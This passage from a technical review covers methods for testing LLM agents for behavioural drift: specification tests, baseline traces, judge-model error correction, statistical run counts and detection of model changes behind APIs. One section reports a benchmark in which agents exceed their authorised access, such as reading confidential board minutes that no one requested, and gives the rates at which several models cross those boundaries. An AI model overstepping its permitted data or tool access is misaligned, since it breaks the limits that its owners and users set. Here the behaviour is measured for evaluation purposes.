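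AgentAssert also combines a specification test and a baseline comparison into one drift score. The score is a weighted sum of the share of conditions the agent broke and the distance between its recent mix of actions and a reference mix from an approved session. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a score of 0.07 could mean that the agent broke a tenth of its conditions, or that it broke none and its mix of actions shifted. Bhardwaj also defines the two components separately, and an owner should look at those instead.

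In the AgentAssay report, Bhardwaj claims that passing a statistical test certifies compliance with such a contract. Unlike the contracts paper, AgentAssay defines k as a number of consecutive observations and δ as a ceiling on the drift score. A pass rate doesn't measure how quickly an agent recovers, so the certificate can't cover the soft guarantee as the contracts paper defines it.

### Testing against a permitted boundary

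A specification can also list what the agent may access. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* tests whether agents stay within a boundary with four parts: the data they may read, the tools they may use, the scope of the task and how long they may continue. In one task, a user asks for a summary of a quarterly financial report. One agent reads the report and emails the summary. Another also opens confidential board minutes to add detail to the summary, which nobody requested and the task didn't require.

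The benchmark contains 648 tasks in seven domains, each with a permitted route to the goal and a tempting shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios, and two other models each tried every task four times. A task qualified automatically if at least one of the eight runs made the required calls and at least two crossed the boundary. Tasks could go through three rounds, and nearly half still failed to qualify and went to human review. Because this procedure selects tasks on which models overstep, the paper rightly calls the benchmark a stress test rather than an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. A person audited 20 of the finished tasks and found the permitted route sound in only 14.

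The test covered thirteen models. A rule-based check compared their tool calls with a list of violations, and a judge model assessed whether each model had completed the task.

| Model (selection) | Task completed | Boundary crossed | Completed without crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
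| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks generally crossed the boundary more often, but ability doesn't fully explain the difference, since the top three models' crossing rates differ by 17 points at almost the same completion rate. Overstepping was also mostly avoidable. On 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished the job without overstepping.

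The study is much less informative about why agents overstep. Three judge models read 600 runs that had crossed the boundary and classified the first violation. By majority vote, 97.4% of these violations served the task. The judges' raw agreement on this was 92.4%, which sounds high, but almost everything received the same label. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

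Here κ was 0.045, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 92.0% agreement. For the reasons behind the failures, κ was 0.085, also close to zero. The paper treats both classifications as exploratory.

### Rerunning the tests every day

A specification test run only before launch will miss changes that the model's provider makes later. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes a system that repeats the tests daily at Yellow.ai, a company that sells customer-service agents. A language model turns plain-language requirements into test cases, which the operator edits. Each case has a script of customer messages, prepared tool responses and a list of pass criteria, such as calling the product lookup before asking why the customer wants to cancel. GPT-4.1 plays the agent at temperature zero and also serves as judge. If a test fails, PRISM drafts a change to the agent's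 instructions for the operator to review.

Over 21 days, PRISM ran the suites of 35 agents a total of 735 times. Every test passed in 728 runs, which Chaitanya and Gundakaram report as "99% production reliability", although the calculation includes no conversations with customers. They count the other seven runs, which involved four agents, as drift that PRISM detected and repaired, but some of these failures may have occurred by chance. Agents had 52 tests on average, so the three weeks included about 38,000 simulated conversations. Hosted models vary even at temperature zero and judges make mistakes, so a few failures are likely even if nothing has changed. Rerunning each failed test several times with the old instructions would have helped to distinguish drift from chance failures.

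The figures also seem slightly inconsistent. Only 34 of the 35 agents (97%) had reached a full pass beforehand. An agent that never passed should have failed on all 21 days, so presumably somebody fixed it or its tests before monitoring began.

PRISM's rerun is still a specification test because the criteria stay the same from day to day. It catches a change only if the change violates a criterion, so it could miss skipped lookups.

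### What a pass proves

A passing trace proves that the recorded run satisfied the written condition. Estimating the agent's success rate on similar requests takes a set of runs, and the uncertainty depends on how many there are. The estimate applies to real customers only as far as the test requests and simulated tools resemble the real ones.

The value of a pass also depends on what the condition covers. The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench checks only whether the database ends up in the right state. By that measure, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues added 37 rules from the written policies, the figure dropped to zero in all three domains. Between 97% and 99% of the traces that had passed the database check broke the same rule, which forbids sending the customer text and calling a tool in the same turn.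 A failure shows that the agent broke a rule, but the owner still has to decide how much that rule matters.

### Unwritten requirements and vague rubrics

The most serious objection to specification testing is that nobody can write down everything they want. A shop may not think to forbid insults until its refund agent insults a customer. The usual reply is that the shop can add the rule then, and graders do often discover requirements as they read outputs, but a rule added afterward doesn't prevent the first insult.

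A better approach, where it applies, is to list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. AgentSpec's rule against spills lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list. The rule prevented 96 dangerous scenarios, and its writers did not need to anticipate each one. The refund agent could similarly be limited to three tools. Approved lists work well for tools and recipients but badly for prose, because nobody can list every acceptable sentence.

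It also matters whether the agent could have known the rule. The boundary in the authorization study rests partly on professional norms that the instructions don't state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of test environments for agents, sorts requirements into those the agent could see, those that appeared only in maintainers' notes, and those the auditors supplied. Only the first group counts towards its main findings. An owner could also sort requirements this way, since breaking an unstated rule usually calls for better instructions, while breaking a stated one points to a problem with the agent.

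Vagueness is a separate problem, and turning a vague sentence into code doesn't remove it, because the code has to use one exact meaning, which may be a bad one. When Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to write a check for "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", the resulting check banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. For rubrics, it helps to replace a general question with several narrow ones. "Was the reply good?" could become "Did it state the amount?" and "Did it say when the money will arrive?". PRISM's judge receives separate criteria in this way, and may count a tool call only if it appears in the log, whatever the agent claims to have done. Narrow questions lose some of the original meaning, since a reply can state the amount and the date and still be rude.

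### Errors by judge models

A judge model can reach a wrong verdict even when the criterion is clear. In the SOPBench comparison, the judge checked each call against an explicit procedure, and the agent's completion of permitted tasks fell from 91% to 24%, mainly because the judge blocked calls it should have allowed. With the judge in place, 98% of forbidden tasks were stopped, but that figure means little on its own because a judge that blocked every call would stop all of them.

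Xiao and colleagues also report results on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, of which 301 are unsafe. They use F1, which is high only when an evaluator catches most unsafe records and raises few false alarms. GPT-4o scored 74.4%, people about 89% and ContrAgent's formal rules 91.8%. The rules missed cases that depended on meaning rather than procedure, and a Gemini 2 judge with a memory of past cases did better than all three. GPT-4o is now old, and newer judges may well do better. But whether an action was safe is probably a clearer question than whether a reply was polite, so these figures give little reason to trust a judge on tone without testing it.

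The practical reply is to let code decide whatever it can and to measure the judge on the rest. People label a sample of traces, and the tester works out a, the share of good runs that the judge passes, and b, the share of bad runs that it wrongly passes. If the true pass rate is q, the judge will report

m = q × a + (1 − q) × b

and therefore

q = (m − b) / (a − b)

If a judge with a = 0.90 and b = 0.10 reports a rate of 86%, the implied true rate is (0.86 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 95%. The correction depends on accurate estimates of a and b, and b is hard to estimate when the agent is reliable because there are few bad runs. The correction applies only to the overall rate and doesn't identify which traces the judge got wrong.

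### Metamorphic relations

Sometimes there is no correct answer for code or a judge to check against. Suppose the shop lets the refund agent offer partial refunds for cosmetic damage. Nobody has decided what a scratched kettle is worth, but the owner can state metamorphic relations between the answers to related requests. A customer who reports a deeper scratch on the same kettle should not get a smaller refund, and rewording the complaint should barely change the amount.

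Such a relation would also have exposed the discount fault. The tester runs the kettle request twice, changing only the amount paid in the order record from 48 dollars to 38. The refund should fall by 10 dollars but stays at 48, which shows that something is wrong.

Random variation complicates this for agents. If the refund agent approves a request in 95% of runs, two runs of the same request will disagree 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of the time. One disagreement between two wordings is therefore weak evidence that the wording matters, so the tester has to compare approval rates over many runs of each.

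Metamorphic relations only partly substitute for a correct answer, because an agent can satisfy them and still be wrong. An agent that refuses every customer responds the same way however a complaint is worded, and one that offers a dollar for any scratch never pays less for a deeper one. Somebody also has to decide whether a relation should hold. Rewording a complaint shouldn't change the response unless the new wording leaves out an important detail, such as that the kettle gave off sparks.

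## Comparing with a saved record of accepted behaviour

A baseline comparison doesn't need anyone to define the right answer, so it can cover behaviour that no rule mentions, such as how the refund agent words an apology or how often it asks for a photograph. But it only works well if people made the record carefully and chose a sensible tolerance.

### Making and using the record

The procedure has seven steps.

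1. Choose the requests. The blog post tianpan.co's *Snapshot Tests Lie When Your Model Is Stochastic* recommends fifty to a few hundred representative inputs. For the refund agent, these should include every kind of case that the rule treats differently, plus rare but expensive ones such as an order just over 200 dollars.
2. Fix the surroundings. Save what each tool returned, the contents of the agent's memory and the date. The date is easy to forget. The kettle arrived 12 days before the recorded run, but two months later an agent that reads the real calendar will find that it arrived more than 70 days ago and will correctly escalate the case.
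3. Run each request several times. tianpan.co suggests ten or twenty. A single run can't show that the agent escalates a case one time in five.
4. Have people read the traces and accept them. If one run in twenty is bad, simply deleting it leaves a record that the agent can't match. The owner should either repair the agent and record again, or keep the run and mark it as a known fault.
5. Store the traces with the version of everything that produced them: the model, its sampling settings, the instructions, the tool descriptions and the control code. If a judge model will compare the runs, note its version too.
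6. Rerun the requests after every deliberate change, and also on a schedule, since providers may change things without notice.
7. Measure the difference from the baseline and have someone read the traces that exceed the tolerance. That person decides whether the agent has become worse, better or merely different.

People tend to skip the last step. tianpan.co describes teams that respond to every failed comparison by running the command that overwrites the saved outputs. After a few months, the record contains whatever the agent did last, and nobody has accepted any of it.

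Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that keeps notes is not the same test object from one week to the next. Restoring the saved memory before each rerun makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the effect of new memories. To measure that effect, a tester can run the requests twice, once with the saved memory and once with the current one.

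Many owners already have traces to build such a record from, because monitoring products store them routinely. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, these products are usually separate from the main test suite, so developers who inspect a trace while debugging rarely turn what they learned into an automatic check. *Chronicle* (2026) offers one way to build such checks from recorded failures. The developer chooses which parts of the recording to rerun with new code, and the software supplies the recorded output for the rest. If the refund agent paid the wrong amount because its control code misread the model's output, the test feeds that same output to the repaired code. Full replay reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times without calling a model. Tests that reran chosen parts flagged all the unrepaired failures and accepted the repairs.

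*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) similarly replaces the model with prepared responses, which makes tests fast and repeatable. These tests check the owner's code but not the model, so they can't detect model drift.

### Fixed requests and live traffic

Rerunning saved requests prevents changes in what customers ask from affecting the result. However, the saved requests include nothing about a product the shop started selling last week, and the saved tool outputs don't show that a courier system has started returning the wrong date. Live traffic includes both, but when a monitor on it raises an alert, the owner first has to find out whether the agent or the customers' requests changed.

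Applying the old mix of requests, as with the holiday escalations, can settle this, but only if requests are sorted into kinds reliably. If a language model assigns the kinds and its provider updates it, requests move from one kind to another and the agent appears to change. The kinds may also be too broad. "Orders older than 30 days" covers both a customer who is one day late and one who is a year late, and the agent may treat them differently. An agent can also alter its own traffic. If word spreads that it refunds scratched kettles without a photograph, more customers will report scratches.

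Fixed requests are also harder to use in conversations, because a customer's second message responds to the agent's first reply. In the saved conversation, the agent asks for the order number and the customer answers "A173". If the agent now starts by asking for a photograph, that answer makes no sense. A tester can have another language model play the customer, which adds a second source of variation. The tester can instead give the agent the saved conversation up to some point and compare only its next step. This is more precise, but the tester can't see how the conversation would have continued after a different opening.

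*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for weighing a deployed system's usefulness against its costs and risks, recommends testing each update on two sets of requests. One set stays the same across versions, and the other is fresh and reflects how requests have shifted. This seems right for most owners, as long as they keep the two results separate.

### A changed payment behind almost the same reply

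Whether a comparison detects a change often depends on the distance measure. Suppose the customer paid 48 dollars for the kettle and 5 dollars for delivery. In March the agent refunded only the kettle, but today it also refunds the delivery charge.

| Part of the trace | March | Today |
|---|---|---|
| First tool call | Look up order: A173 | Look up order: A173 |
| Second tool call | Pay refund: A173, 48 dollars | Pay refund: A173, 53 dollars |
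| Reply | I'm sorry the kettle arrived broken. Your refund is on its way and should arrive within five days. | I'm sorry the kettle arrived broken. Your refund is on its way and should arrive in five days. |

The customer received an extra 5 dollars, but the replies differ by one preposition. The common measures give very different results.

| Measure | Result | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text of the reply | Different | Yes, because of the preposition |
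| Similarity of the replies, by word counts | 0.94 out of 1 | No, if the threshold is 0.90 |
| Judge model that reads only the replies | Probably equivalent | Probably not |
| Edit distance between tool names | 0 | No |
| Field-by-field difference | Amount rose from 48 to 53 | Yes |

The new behaviour may be an improvement. The shop might want to refund delivery when goods arrive broken, and the agent hasn't paid more than the customer spent. Someone still ought to know about it, since an extra 5 dollars on every refund adds up.

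### Comparing two runs

Exact comparison suits order numbers and amounts. On prose it fails constantly, as Yagubyan's repeated runs showed.

A field-by-field difference compares each named field of the trace separately. tianpan.co suggests requiring strict equality for fields with a stable form, such as a price or a yes-or-no decision, and comparing meaning for fields that contain prose. Someone has to exclude fields that differ in every run, such as timestamps and payment references, and can easily exclude one that matters. A field-by-field difference is still the best single measure for an agent that handles money, because it covers the arguments of tool calls.

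To compare meaning, testers often use an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two such lists u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A crude version of the comparison only counts words. Each of the two replies contains 18 different words, and they have 17 in common, so the similarity is 17/18, or 0.94. tianpan.co gives 0.85 to 0.95 as the usual range for the threshold. Embeddings handle rephrasing well, but they can score two texts as close when only a number or a "not" has changed, and those words often matter most in a refund.

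Embedding scores can also depend on features that have little to do with meaning. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a company's tool that compares users' prompts to a coding agent with short reference texts about good practice and known mistakes. Wang measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance. When the reference texts were maxims like "simplicity over cleverness", the AUC was 0.51. Rewriting them as first-person sentences about concrete tasks raised it to 0.79. The test used only 100 synthetic prompts and scored what users wrote, so the numbers don't carry over to agents' replies. Still, the results suggest that an owner should test any threshold on labelled examples before relying on it.

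Yagubyan's similarity score is based on edit distance between tool sequences, which detects skipped and repeated steps but gives every edit the same weight. Compared with a lookup followed by a payment, a run that looks up the order twice before paying scores 1/3, for one edit in three calls, and so does a run that looks up the order once and pays the customer twice.

A judge model can weigh such differences and explain its answer. It should receive the whole traces, because the replies alone wouldn't reveal the extra 5 dollars. Showing it each pair in both orders also helps, in case it favours whichever comes first. Owners should keep the judge's version fixed, or rerun the old comparisons whenever it changes.

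### Comparing two sets of runs

None of these measures, applied to one pair of runs, can show that something has become more frequent. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two whole sets. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use it to compare language models. It starts from a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two runs are. With b and b′ standing for runs from the baseline, and c and c′ for current runs,

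MMD = E[k(b, b′)] + E[k(c, c′)] − 2 E[k(b, c)]

where E means the average over pairs. If nothing has changed, runs resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own, and the result is close to zero.

The agent looked up the order first in 98% of accepted runs and now does so in 80%. Let k be 1 if two runs agree on this feature and 0 otherwise. Two baseline runs agree 96.1% of the time, two current runs agree 68.0% of the time, and a baseline run and a current run agree 78.8% of the time. The MMD is 0.961 + 0.680 − 2 × 0.788, or about 0.065.

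The kernel k determines which changes the test can detect. If k is 1 only when two full replies match word for word, a small sample may contain no matches, and the test then can't detect a change. Gao and colleagues had more success with a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. A kernel that records only whether each run passed the specification can detect only a change in the pass rate. The kernel has to include the arguments of tool calls to detect the 53-dollar payments.

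Abbas and colleagues propose a simpler statistic for comparing consecutive versions t and t+1 of a system:

D(t, t+1) = P[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome version t chooses for it, such as answering, escalating or authorising an action. Suppose that on 100 saved requests, the new refund agent pays five customers whom the old one escalated, and escalates five whom the old one paid. D is then 10%, although the overall escalation rate is unchanged.

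Abbas and colleagues warn that a nonzero D "is not itself a failure", because an update may improve outcomes. They use the rate to find requests that someone should inspect. They also note that it can't detect a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same, so the extra 5 dollars would leave D at zero. They therefore want testers to score correctness separately.

The formula also assumes that each version always chooses the same outcome for a given request. Two runs of an unchanged agent can disagree, so a tester should also run the old version twice and compare D with the rate of disagreement between those runs. *RADE* is a conceptual paper and includes no experiment with D, so its usefulness in practice is still unknown.

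### Setting the tolerance

The accepted runs show how much the agent varies when nothing has changed. The tester splits them at random into two halves, measures the distance between the halves, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. A reasonable tolerance is the 95th percentile of these distances.

In the shop's 500 accepted traces, the agent skipped the initial lookup ten times, so its lookup rate was 98%. If a tester splits these traces at random into halves of 250, the lookup rates of the two halves differ by no more than 1.6 percentage points in about 89% of splits, and by no more than 2.4 points in about 98%. The tolerance is therefore 2.4 points. A later fall to 97% is within the tolerance and gives no reason to suspect a change in behaviour, but a fall to 80% is far outside it. Rates vary more in smaller sets, so the halves should be about as large as the sets the tester will compare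 later.

A permutation test uses the same idea after a rerun. The tester pools the March runs with today's, shuffles the labels "March" and "today" many times, and recalculates the distance after each shuffle. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is unlikely to explain it. Shuffling the labels separately for each request is best, because it keeps the same requests in the same proportions in both groups.

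Both methods can make the tolerance too small if the whole baseline comes from one afternoon. Those runs share the same server load and perhaps the same hardware, so they will resemble each other more than runs from different weeks. Spreading the recording over several days gives a more realistic range.

An alert should require that a difference is both larger than natural variation and large enough to matter. With enough runs, even a fall from 98.0% to 97.8% will exceed natural variation, but few owners would care about it. How large a difference must be to matter is a business decision, and the threshold should vary by feature. For example, a shop may accept a 10-point change in how often the agent apologises but no change in the amount it pays on a saved request.

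A fixed tolerance can miss a small change that persists. If the lookup rate falls to 96% and stays there, the drop never exceeds the tolerance of 2.4 points. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) can detect this by adding up each week's shortfall beyond a small allowance. With an allowance of half a point, the total grows by 1.5 points a week and passes an alert level of 5 in the fourth week. Bhardwaj mentions a tool, agentrial, that combines repeated runs of an agent with CUSUM, but notes that no paper describes its theory.

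### Has the model behind the API changed?

An owner who rents a model can also test it directly, without running the agent. Such a test shows only whether the provider still serves the same model, but it can be very cheap.

Gao and colleagues applied MMD to this problem in 2024. In their simulations, each model continued 25 passages from Wikipedia, and they compared up to 50 tokens of each continuation. With ten continuations per passage, the test detected alterations such as storing the model's weights at lower precision in a median of 77.4% of trials. They then examined 31 commercial endpoints for versions of Meta's Llama, where an endpoint is one provider's service for one model. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

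A reply reveals only which tokens the model happened to draw. Some providers also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its top-ranked tokens, and these contain much more information. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in return. They repeat this, average the log probability a_i of each token i before and after a given moment, and calculate

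S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i(before) − a_i(after)|

where n is the number of different tokens that appeared. On deliberately altered copies of five small models, this method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. It could detect a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 0.14 dollars a year instead of 146.

They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. To exclude ordinary noise and trivial shifts, they raised an alert only when S was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and greater than 1.0. This produced 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 involved models with public weights, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Two providers didn't reply, and two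 declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the gateway OpenRouter returned them.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes from the output alone. They use the near ties between tokens that cause hosted models to vary at temperature zero. Their software tries many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The model's answer to such a prompt varies, but even a small change to its weights usually breaks the tie, after which it always gives the same token. If two tokens tie exactly, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving three identical answers to one prompt, but only about a 0.1% chance of doing so on all of five prompts.

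They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was a redirect from one Mistral model to an entirely different one, which the provider Together AI's public changelog confirms. No other change in either study is directly confirmed by a provider's records. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, they found suitable prompts for 73% to 78% of them, depending on the budget.

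The owner can't tell from either method whether the refund agent behaves differently. New server hardware may shift a model's probabilities without changing any payments, and a new tool description can change the agent while the model stays the same. The best use for these methods is probably to alert the owner to rerun the saved requests that day. The 2025 paper recommends much the same thing.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, come closer to agent behaviour by testing which tool a model chooses. They run 20 prompts 50 times each, and every prompt offers several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar tools with different names. They compare the choices using MMD and a permutation test. The method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarms in 36 comparisons of a model with itself. Providers often add their own instructions to a customer's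 request, and these alter a model's wording more than its choice of tool. In experiments with such instructions, AgentProv wrongly reported a substituted model in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for the test by Gao and colleagues.

This robustness helps a customer check whether a reseller supplies the advertised model. An agent's owner might prefer to get the alarm. If a provider quietly adds an instruction to keep answers short, the refund agent may stop explaining its decisions even though the model is the same.

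### Switching models during a conversation

Sometimes the owner's software switches models partway through a conversation, for instance because the first provider is overloaded or the case has become difficult. The second model then has to continue from messages the first model wrote. A baseline made from single-model conversations doesn't cover this.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect with nine models from several providers. In each test, model A wrote every turn except the last and model B wrote the last one. They compared B's score s with its score on the same conversation when it had written every turn itself:

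Δ(A→B) = average of [s(A→B) − s(B→B)]

They ran every combination on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, a model answers ten questions about a passage, and the score is the word overlap between its last answer and the reference answer. In Multi-IF, the user adds requirements, such as a length or a keyword, in each of three turns, and the model succeeds only if its last reply meets all of them.

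| Earlier turns | Last turn | Benchmark | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | Multi-IF | +13.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | Multi-IF | +9.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Multi-IF | −7.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-nano | CoQA | +4.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | DeepSeek-v3.2 | CoQA | −4.5 |

Of the 72 possible switches, 16 had a statistically significant effect on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about four on each. The two rows with Claude Haiku and GPT-5-nano show that the direction of the switch matters. A weak model often did better after a stronger one had written the earlier turns, perhaps because it continued in a format that already met the requirements.

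Much of this variation between pairs can be predicted from the individual models. Khraishi and colleagues gave each model one number for its effect on the model that follows it and another for how it responds to other models' text. The sum of the two numbers explained 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. An owner with many models could use these numbers to decide which pairs to test first.

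As in the goal-drift experiments, the run without a switch is a control condition, not an accepted baseline. The benchmarks also involve no tools, and the models date from 2025, so effect sizes may differ for a current agent. But Khraishi and colleagues' advice applies directly to saved records. They recommend logging which model wrote each turn, watching the first turn after a switch, and replaying old conversations through a candidate model before sending it real ones.

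For the refund agent, the saved set should include conversations in which a cheaper model has already promised something. On CoQA, the last model sometimes seemed to stay consistent with earlier answers instead of rechecking the passage, even though the passage was still available. If the cheaper model has told a customer that a refund is coming for an order delivered 45 days ago, the owner needs to know whether the stronger model will apply the 30-day rule or keep the promise.

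## How many runs each check needs

With a limited number of runs, an unchanged agent may by chance produce an unusual batch and cause a false alarm, and one that has got worse may produce a good batch that hides the change. For example, if the refund agent's lookup rate has fallen to 80%, there is still an 11% chance that ten runs will all include the lookup. These errors come from sampling, so they occur even if every run gets the right verdict.

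Statisticians write α for the probability of a false alarm, also called the significance level, and β for the probability of missing a change of a given size. The power of a test, 1 − β, is the probability of catching that change. The owner chooses α, the power and the smallest change worth catching, and these determine the number of runs. The calculations below use 5% significance and 90% power unless otherwise noted.

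### Testing a specification

Suppose the refund agent never pays more than the customer paid in 300 test runs. If its true violation rate is p, a batch of n independent runs is clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 runs contain no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 0.99%. For n runs without a violation, the bound is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. If one of the 300 runs contains a violation, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and getting it back under 1% takes 473 runs in total, with no second violation.

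No number of clean runs can prove that an agent never breaks a rule. An agent that overpays once in 1,000 refunds has a 74% chance of completing 300 test runs without overpaying. At that rate, a shop that pays 10,000 refunds a month would make about ten overpayments in that time. For a rule with no acceptable exceptions, blocking the action in code is much more reliable than sampling.

The calculation also assumes independent runs. If the 300 runs consist of 30 requests repeated ten times each, and the agent tends to handle a given request the same way every time, the repeats add little. With m repeats per request and a correlation ρ between them, n runs are worth only

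n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55, and the upper bound rises to 5.3%. Bhardwaj points out in the AgentAssay report that some providers cache their replies to identical inputs, which makes repeats look more consistent than they really are.

Many rules tolerate some failures. For these, Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. The tester computes a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true pass rate and compares it with the required rate θ. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above θ and fails if the whole interval is below θ. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. If the shop requires polite replies in 85% of runs and observes 90%, the agent passes only if the interval's lower end is at least 85%, and otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

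| Runs | Polite replies | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

An ordinary test would have passed the agent after 50 runs, although the evidence was still compatible with a rate of 80%. In Bhardwaj's scheme, when the result for a new release is inconclusive, a person decides whether to order more runs or accept the risk. This seems clearly better than forcing a pass or fail result.

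### Comparing two estimated rates

In a baseline comparison the old rate is an estimate as well. With p₁ for the old rate, p₂ for the new one and p̄ for their average, the number of runs needed on each side is approximately

n = [z_{1−α/2} √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_{1−β} √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.960 for 5% significance and 1.282 for 90% power. For the fall in lookups from 98% to 80%, this gives

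(1.960 × 0.4425 + 1.282 × 0.4238)² / 0.18² = 61.4

or 62 runs on each side. A fall from 93% to 90% takes 1,814. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving the change that the owner wants to catch roughly quadruples the runs.

| Fall | One rate against a fixed threshold | Two estimated rates, each side | Two estimated rates, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% to 80% | 20 | 62 | 124 |
| 93% to 90% | 870 | 1,814 | 3,628 |

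The numbers in the second column assume the old rate is known exactly, as it would be if the owner had written it into the specification. They are much smaller because only the new rate is uncertain. When both rates are estimates, their errors add, so the variance of the difference is about twice as large and each side needs about twice as many runs. Because both sides must be run, the total is roughly four times as large, or six times in the first row. These formulas are approximations, and exact calculations for small samples often give slightly higher numbers. For instance, the 20 in the table becomes 25.

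A stored baseline saves half the work, since the owner runs the old agent only once. But a small baseline limits how small a change later comparisons can detect. The shop has 500 accepted traces. If 93% of them passed some test, the standard error of that rate is 1.14 percentage points. To catch a three-point fall with 90% power, the difference between the old and new rates must have a standard error of at most 0.93 points, so 500 accepted traces are too few, however many times the owner runs the new agent. Most owners record a baseline before they know how small a change they will want to detect, so it makes sense to record more traces than seem necessary.

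Bhardwaj uses a one-sided formula, which tests only for declines and requires 48 and 1,476 runs on each side for the same two falls. AgentAssay then reports a regression only if the difference is statistically significant and the observed fall is at least δ, the smallest fall that matters. The second condition sensibly screens out trivial differences, but it makes the power lower than Bhardwaj claims. If the true fall is exactly δ, the observed fall will be smaller than δ about half the time, so the rule catches only about half of such regressions, however many runs are used. Bhardwaj's proof concludes that the power is still 1 − β, which can't be right, because both conditions can't hold more often than the second holds alone. An owner who wants to catch an 18-point fall should set δ well below 18 points.

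For routine checks, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per test case and says this is enough to detect falls of 15 points or more. By the report's own formula, catching a fall from 95% to 80% takes 79 runs on each side, and 30 would catch it only about 56% of the time. Bhardwaj sets the cap because of cost, putting a complex run on a leading model at 5 to 15 dollars. At that price, the 1,814 new runs needed to find a three-point fall in one rate would cost between 9,000 and 27,000 dollars, which few owners will pay.

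### Watching many measures

An owner who records whole traces can track dozens of features, and each one is another opportunity for a false alarm. If an unchanged agent has 20 independent measures and the owner tests each at 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of measures, so each of the 20 is tested at 0.25%. This keeps the overall false alarm probability at or below 5%, even if the measures are correlated, but it requires more runs. Detecting the fall from 98% to 80% now takes 110 runs on each side instead of 62, and detecting the fall from 93% to 90% takes about 3,200.

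Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which gives the same protection as the plain Bonferroni correction with somewhat more power. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/20, the next with α/19, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit. The owner can save more runs by deciding in advance which measures may raise an alert. The other measures can still help explain an alert.

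### Looking repeatedly

Repeating a test also raises the chance of a false alarm. An owner who tests fresh runs every week at the 5% significance level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the agent never changes. If the owner instead adds each week's runs to a growing total and retests the total, the chance rises more slowly because consecutive tests share data, but it still reaches about 19% after ten equally spaced tests. The formulas for a fixed number of runs apply only if the owner decides on that number beforehand and tests once.

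Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester chooses an acceptable pass rate and an unacceptable one, and after every run updates a score that measures how much better the unacceptable rate fits the results. Suppose the acceptable rate is 90% and the unacceptable rate is 80%. Each passed run adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, to the score, and each failed run adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the agent passes the check if the score falls to −2.25 and fails it if the score reaches 2.89.

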